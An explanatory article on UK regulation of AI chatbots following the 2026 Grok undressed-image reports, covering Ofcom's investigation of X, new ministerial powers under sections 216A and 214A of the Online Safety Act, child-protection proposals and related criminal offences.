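Ofcom's first major AI case concerned Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. People can use Grok through its account on the social network X or as a standalone service. At the start of January 2026, widespread reports described people using the account on X to make and share undressed images of real people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom could investigate X over these images but concluded that it could not investigate xAI for creating illegal images on the standalone service. By the end of April, Parliament had given ministers the power to close that gap.

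### The investigation into X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in the UK. X replied in time. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X's provider, X Internet Unlimited Company. It wanted to know whether the company had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken steps to keep users from seeing child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent, and removed such material quickly. It also examined whether X used effective age checks to keep children from pornography.

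One duty in the case that matters particularly for AI requires a provider to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. A new image generator could well be such a change. If so, X should have considered how people might misuse it before releasing it. Ofcom could then find a breach by examining X's planning, without ruling on any particular picture.

By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop people using the Grok account to create intimate images. Ofcom welcomed this but continued its investigation to find out what had gone wrong.

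The standalone Grok service was harder to regulate. Suppose a man asks Grok to undress a photo of a colleague. X's duties over illegal content apply if he does this on X and posts the result, but not if he uses the standalone service and keeps the image to himself. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) confirmed that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone service because of the limits on the Act's coverage of chatbots. The pornography rules would require xAI to check the man's age, but not to refuse his request.

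The man would be breaking the law, even though the company had no matching safety duty under the Act. Sharing such an image without consent was already a crime, and creating or requesting one became a crime on 6 February.

Ofcom continued to question xAI and was considering whether to investigate its age checks. On the same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It would examine whether the companies had processed personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they had built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 26 January.

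Ofcom later found a problem with pornography on X that had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. According to Ofcom's running record of the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), accounts that X had not verified as belonging to adults could still access some pornography behind its age gates, but only under specific conditions. X immediately changed its system so that the gates worked consistently.

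On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It set aside the questions about X's children's risk assessment, protection of children and handling of complaints about content harmful to them. It made no finding on these duties and may return to them if new information emerges. In early December the investigation was still open, with no finding of a breach, and Ofcom had not published the update it had promised for later in the year.

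After nearly eleven months, Ofcom's work has led to a repair of X's age gates, but Ofcom has not yet ruled on the images that prompted the case. A final decision could help settle whether images posted by a social network's own chatbot count as user-generated, though Ofcom could avoid the question by relying on images that people posted themselves.

### Nudification sites and the pornography rules

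Before it opened the X case, Ofcom had fined a "nudification" site, which uses AI to turn ordinary photos into nude ones, for lacking robust age checks. The fine was one of Ofcom's first six under the Act.

The fine addressed only part of the harm, because the pornography rules only protect children from seeing sexual images. Age checks can stop a 14-year-old from using such a site, but they don't protect a woman whose adult colleague uploads her photo. The same limit applies to AI companions that generate pornographic images, and would have applied to any case Ofcom brought against xAI over age checks.

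### From the gap to a new power

Ministers were already considering chatbots before the Grok reports made the issue urgent. In December 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a Commons committee that the government would look at how to regulate them. In February 2026 the government announced a crackdown on illegal content from chatbots. PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* linked the crackdown directly to Grok. On 16 February the Prime Minister announced powers to act quickly on a consultation about children's lives online, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), without waiting for another Act.

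The government added the power over AI to a bill on crime and policing that was already well advanced in the House of Lords. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April and inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The power took effect that day, but AI companies will have duties under it only if ministers make regulations.

### What section 216A allows

Ministers may use the power to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences, for example by using a chatbot to plan a fraud.

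An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of it can do so and however little of its content comes from AI. The definition includes standalone Grok, private companion apps, a shop's customer service bot and an online photo editor. Ministers can exempt some kinds of service or set thresholds, so the eventual rules may be much narrower. A model that someone downloads and runs entirely on a home computer is probably outside the definition, because no internet service is generating the content.

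The requirement that illegal content be user-generated limits Ofcom's present powers over chatbots on social networks. Section 216A drops that requirement for AI-generated content. It also lets ministers rewrite the Act's provisions on bots, which they could do to address the problem of inferring criminal intent when nobody planned what a model produced.

Ministers could require AI companies to:

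- assess the risk of illegal content and take measures against it;
- let people report content and make complaints;
- report child sexual abuse content to the authorities;
- act against fraudulent advertisements, whether or not AI generated them.

Some of these duties could be stricter than those for social networks. Social networks must take preventive steps against priority offences, but their duties over other illegal content are lighter. Ministers could require AI companies to take preventive steps against all illegal content.

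Ofcom would be the regulator. The regulations could let it charge AI companies fees, demand information from them, investigate them and fine them. They could also require Ofcom to study the risks of AI services and let it write codes of practice. Ofcom could be allowed to issue notices about AI-generated terrorist and child sexual abuse content, similar to those it can already issue to other services. The rules could also cover companies based abroad, provided they had the same kind of link to the UK that the Act already requires of social networks.

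Because the power concerns illegal content and crime, it does not extend to harmful advice that is legal. Ministers also cannot use it to change the Act's definition of harm.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve a draft of the regulations before ministers can make them. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they lay draft regulations before then. The regulations themselves have no deadline. By early December no draft under section 216A appeared to have reached Parliament.

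### Rewriting an Act by regulation

The main objection to section 216A was that it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation, which British lawyers call a Henry VIII power. In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, one critic told the website Tech Policy Press that the problem was the use of such wide-ranging powers. Computing's *Government seeks sweeping powers to tackle online harms* reported warnings that the plans would weaken democratic scrutiny and give ministers too much power.

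Computing also described the plans as letting ministers change the rules without "full parliamentary approval". That is accurate only in a limited sense, because Parliament must still approve the regulations. However, it normally has to accept or reject them as a whole, whereas members can examine and amend each clause of a bill. The difference matters because the regulations will contain most of the important choices, including which chatbots to cover and what their makers must do.

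The government replied in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) from the Home Office, the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It argued that AI was changing quickly and that ministers needed to be able to act without waiting for another suitable bill. They could not put detailed duties in the bill because they had not finished consulting and did not yet know which measures would work. The memorandum also called the power predictable, since it served only the two purposes and any new duties would resemble existing ones.

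The argument about speed is fair if the alternative is a new Act, given how long the Online Safety Act took. But more than seven months after Royal Assent, the power had created no new duties for AI companies.

The argument about limits is weaker. The power covers only illegal content, so ministers cannot use it to regulate lawful speech directly, but they can use it to amend almost any part of the Act, change its definitions and decide how strict the duties should be. A company can tell from section 216A what subjects the rules will cover, but not whether the rules will apply to it.

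### The separate power over children

Parliament created a second power in the same month. Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added section 214A to the Online Safety Act. The section lets ministers require companies to keep children off particular internet services or features, or to limit children's use of them.

| | Section 216A | Section 214A |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Anyone in the UK | Children up to an age that ministers choose |
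| Harm addressed | Illegal AI-generated content and AI-assisted priority offences | Any risk of harm to those children, including from legal content |
| What companies may have to do | Assess risks, take safety measures, report abuse | Block or limit access to a service or feature |
| Whether ministers must use it | No | Yes, as they consider appropriate after the consultation |

For children, section 214A could therefore deal with much of what section 216A leaves out. Ministers could restrict a private companion app even if it is not a social network or search engine. They could limit how long children use it each day, or switch off a single feature. Neither power would protect adults who receive harmful but legal advice from such an app.

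Under section 214A, Ofcom must carry out research or give advice when ministers ask, as far as reasonably practicable, and publish the advice. It does not decide which services children may use.

### What ministers have announced for chatbots

The consultation drew more than 116,000 responses between March and May 2026. DSIT published its first decisions on 15 June in a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Children under 18 would lose access to chatbots whose main purpose is to provide sexual relationships. General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were over 18 to access features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

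Unlike the present pornography rules, the new restriction would also apply to companions that exchange only explicit text.

The proposal is less clear about ordinary chatbots that a child can persuade to talk about sex. Kendall's foreword to the statement refers to features "specifically designed" for explicit interaction, while the chapter on chatbots refers to features that "enable" it. Under the narrower wording, a company might argue that its model has no such feature and that the child got around its safeguards. The regulations will have to settle whether these chatbots are covered.

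Respondents strongly supported the proposal. In the survey for parents, 95% wanted restrictions on what chatbots can do. Parents who answer such a survey may be more worried than others, so the figure does not measure national opinion. DSIT also acknowledged that chatbots have benefits, including help with schoolwork and support for some disabled children, which partly explains why it did not propose a general ban.

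DSIT was more cautious about emotional dependence. It recorded concerns that chatbots imitating friendship could lead children to form unhealthy attachments, but said it was still examining which features caused the greatest risk. It called the evidence on children's development and critical thinking inconclusive. A month later the government announced that chatbots would have to introduce breaks for users under 18, as MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reported. Breaks might interrupt long conversations but would not change what the chatbots said afterwards.

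These plans would give Ofcom more to enforce. In *June progress statement*, a letter to Ofcom's chair and chief executive dated 15 June, Kendall (2026) promised to fund the extra work and asked for regular public updates on Ofcom's enforcement. She had already asked the chair to review urgently whether Ofcom had the right capabilities.

By September responsibility had moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), under Lisa Nandy. On 8 September she told the Commons that the government would legislate to make major technology companies build protections against nude images into children's phones and tablets, as Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records. She also promised to require that apps used by children prevent them from accessing or sharing nudity. Her statement contained no separate measure for chatbots, although the rule for apps could affect chatbots that generate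 images. The plan for mandatory breaks remained in DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), which the department updated on 18 September.

The first regulations will deal with social media. In its July response, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), DSIT said it would lay them before Parliament by the end of the year and introduce further regulations within a year, so the rules on chatbots may not come until July 2027. On 7 December, DCMS announced in *Childhood first* (2026) that the minimum age for social media accounts would rise to 16 in May 2027. Self (2026), in *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*, gives the date as 26 May and reports that the government expects the ban to cover X. If it does, a 15-year-old would lose her X account and her access to Grok through it, but the ban alone would not stop her from using the standalone Grok service.

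### Criminal law, product rules and stronger enforcement

The Crime and Policing Act also created criminal offences to deal with harmful AI alongside Ofcom's regulation, but lawyers describe them differently. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports a new offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes offences that apply to individuals and companies and are aimed at tools for generating intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

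The narrower description has more support. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes an offence covering AI models "optimised" to create child sexual abuse material, which is much narrower than an offence covering any chatbot that produces it. Clyde & Co also describes the new regulation-making power as a change to section 216, although the Act inserted a separate section, so its summary of the offence may be imprecise too.

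An offence of the narrower kind suits a tool built for abuse. It is much less useful against a general chatbot that occasionally produces an illegal image despite its developer's safeguards. Regulation can require the developer to assess that risk and improve those safeguards before anyone proves a crime, and it can be used alongside the offence. Since 29 June, under the same Act, a company commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority, which makes it harder for the company to put all the blame on one employee.

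Nandy's plan for phones and tablets is closer to product safety law. It would build the protection into the device, so it could work whichever app or chatbot supplied a nude image. Apple and Google had already offered changes, but she told MPs that these did not match the scale of the problem. Even if the system worked reliably, it would deal only with nudity and children, not with dangerous advice from a chatbot.

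Setting up a separate AI regulator would be a larger change, and ministers would almost certainly need another Act to do it. Section 216A instead builds on Ofcom's existing powers and gives the new functions to Ofcom.

Some of the people who shaped the Online Safety Act think Ofcom should first make fuller use of its existing powers. Four of them gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister who oversaw the 2019 white paper, argued that the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee on the draft bill, objected to Ofcom's view that platforms have no general duty to look for illegal content proactively. He argued that Parliament had intended platforms to find it without waiting for complaints.

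The witnesses were judging a law they had helped to create, and Wright acknowledged that he was not impartial. Their disagreement still matters for AI because, if chatbot companies receive the same duties as social networks, Collins's reading would favour checking replies before users see them.

Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law whose work influenced the Act, told the committee that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act names, such as takedown systems and age checks. This gives ministers a reason to state in any regulations under section 216A exactly what a chatbot company must do. But Wright warned that detailed lists of rules for online services go out of date almost as soon as they are written.
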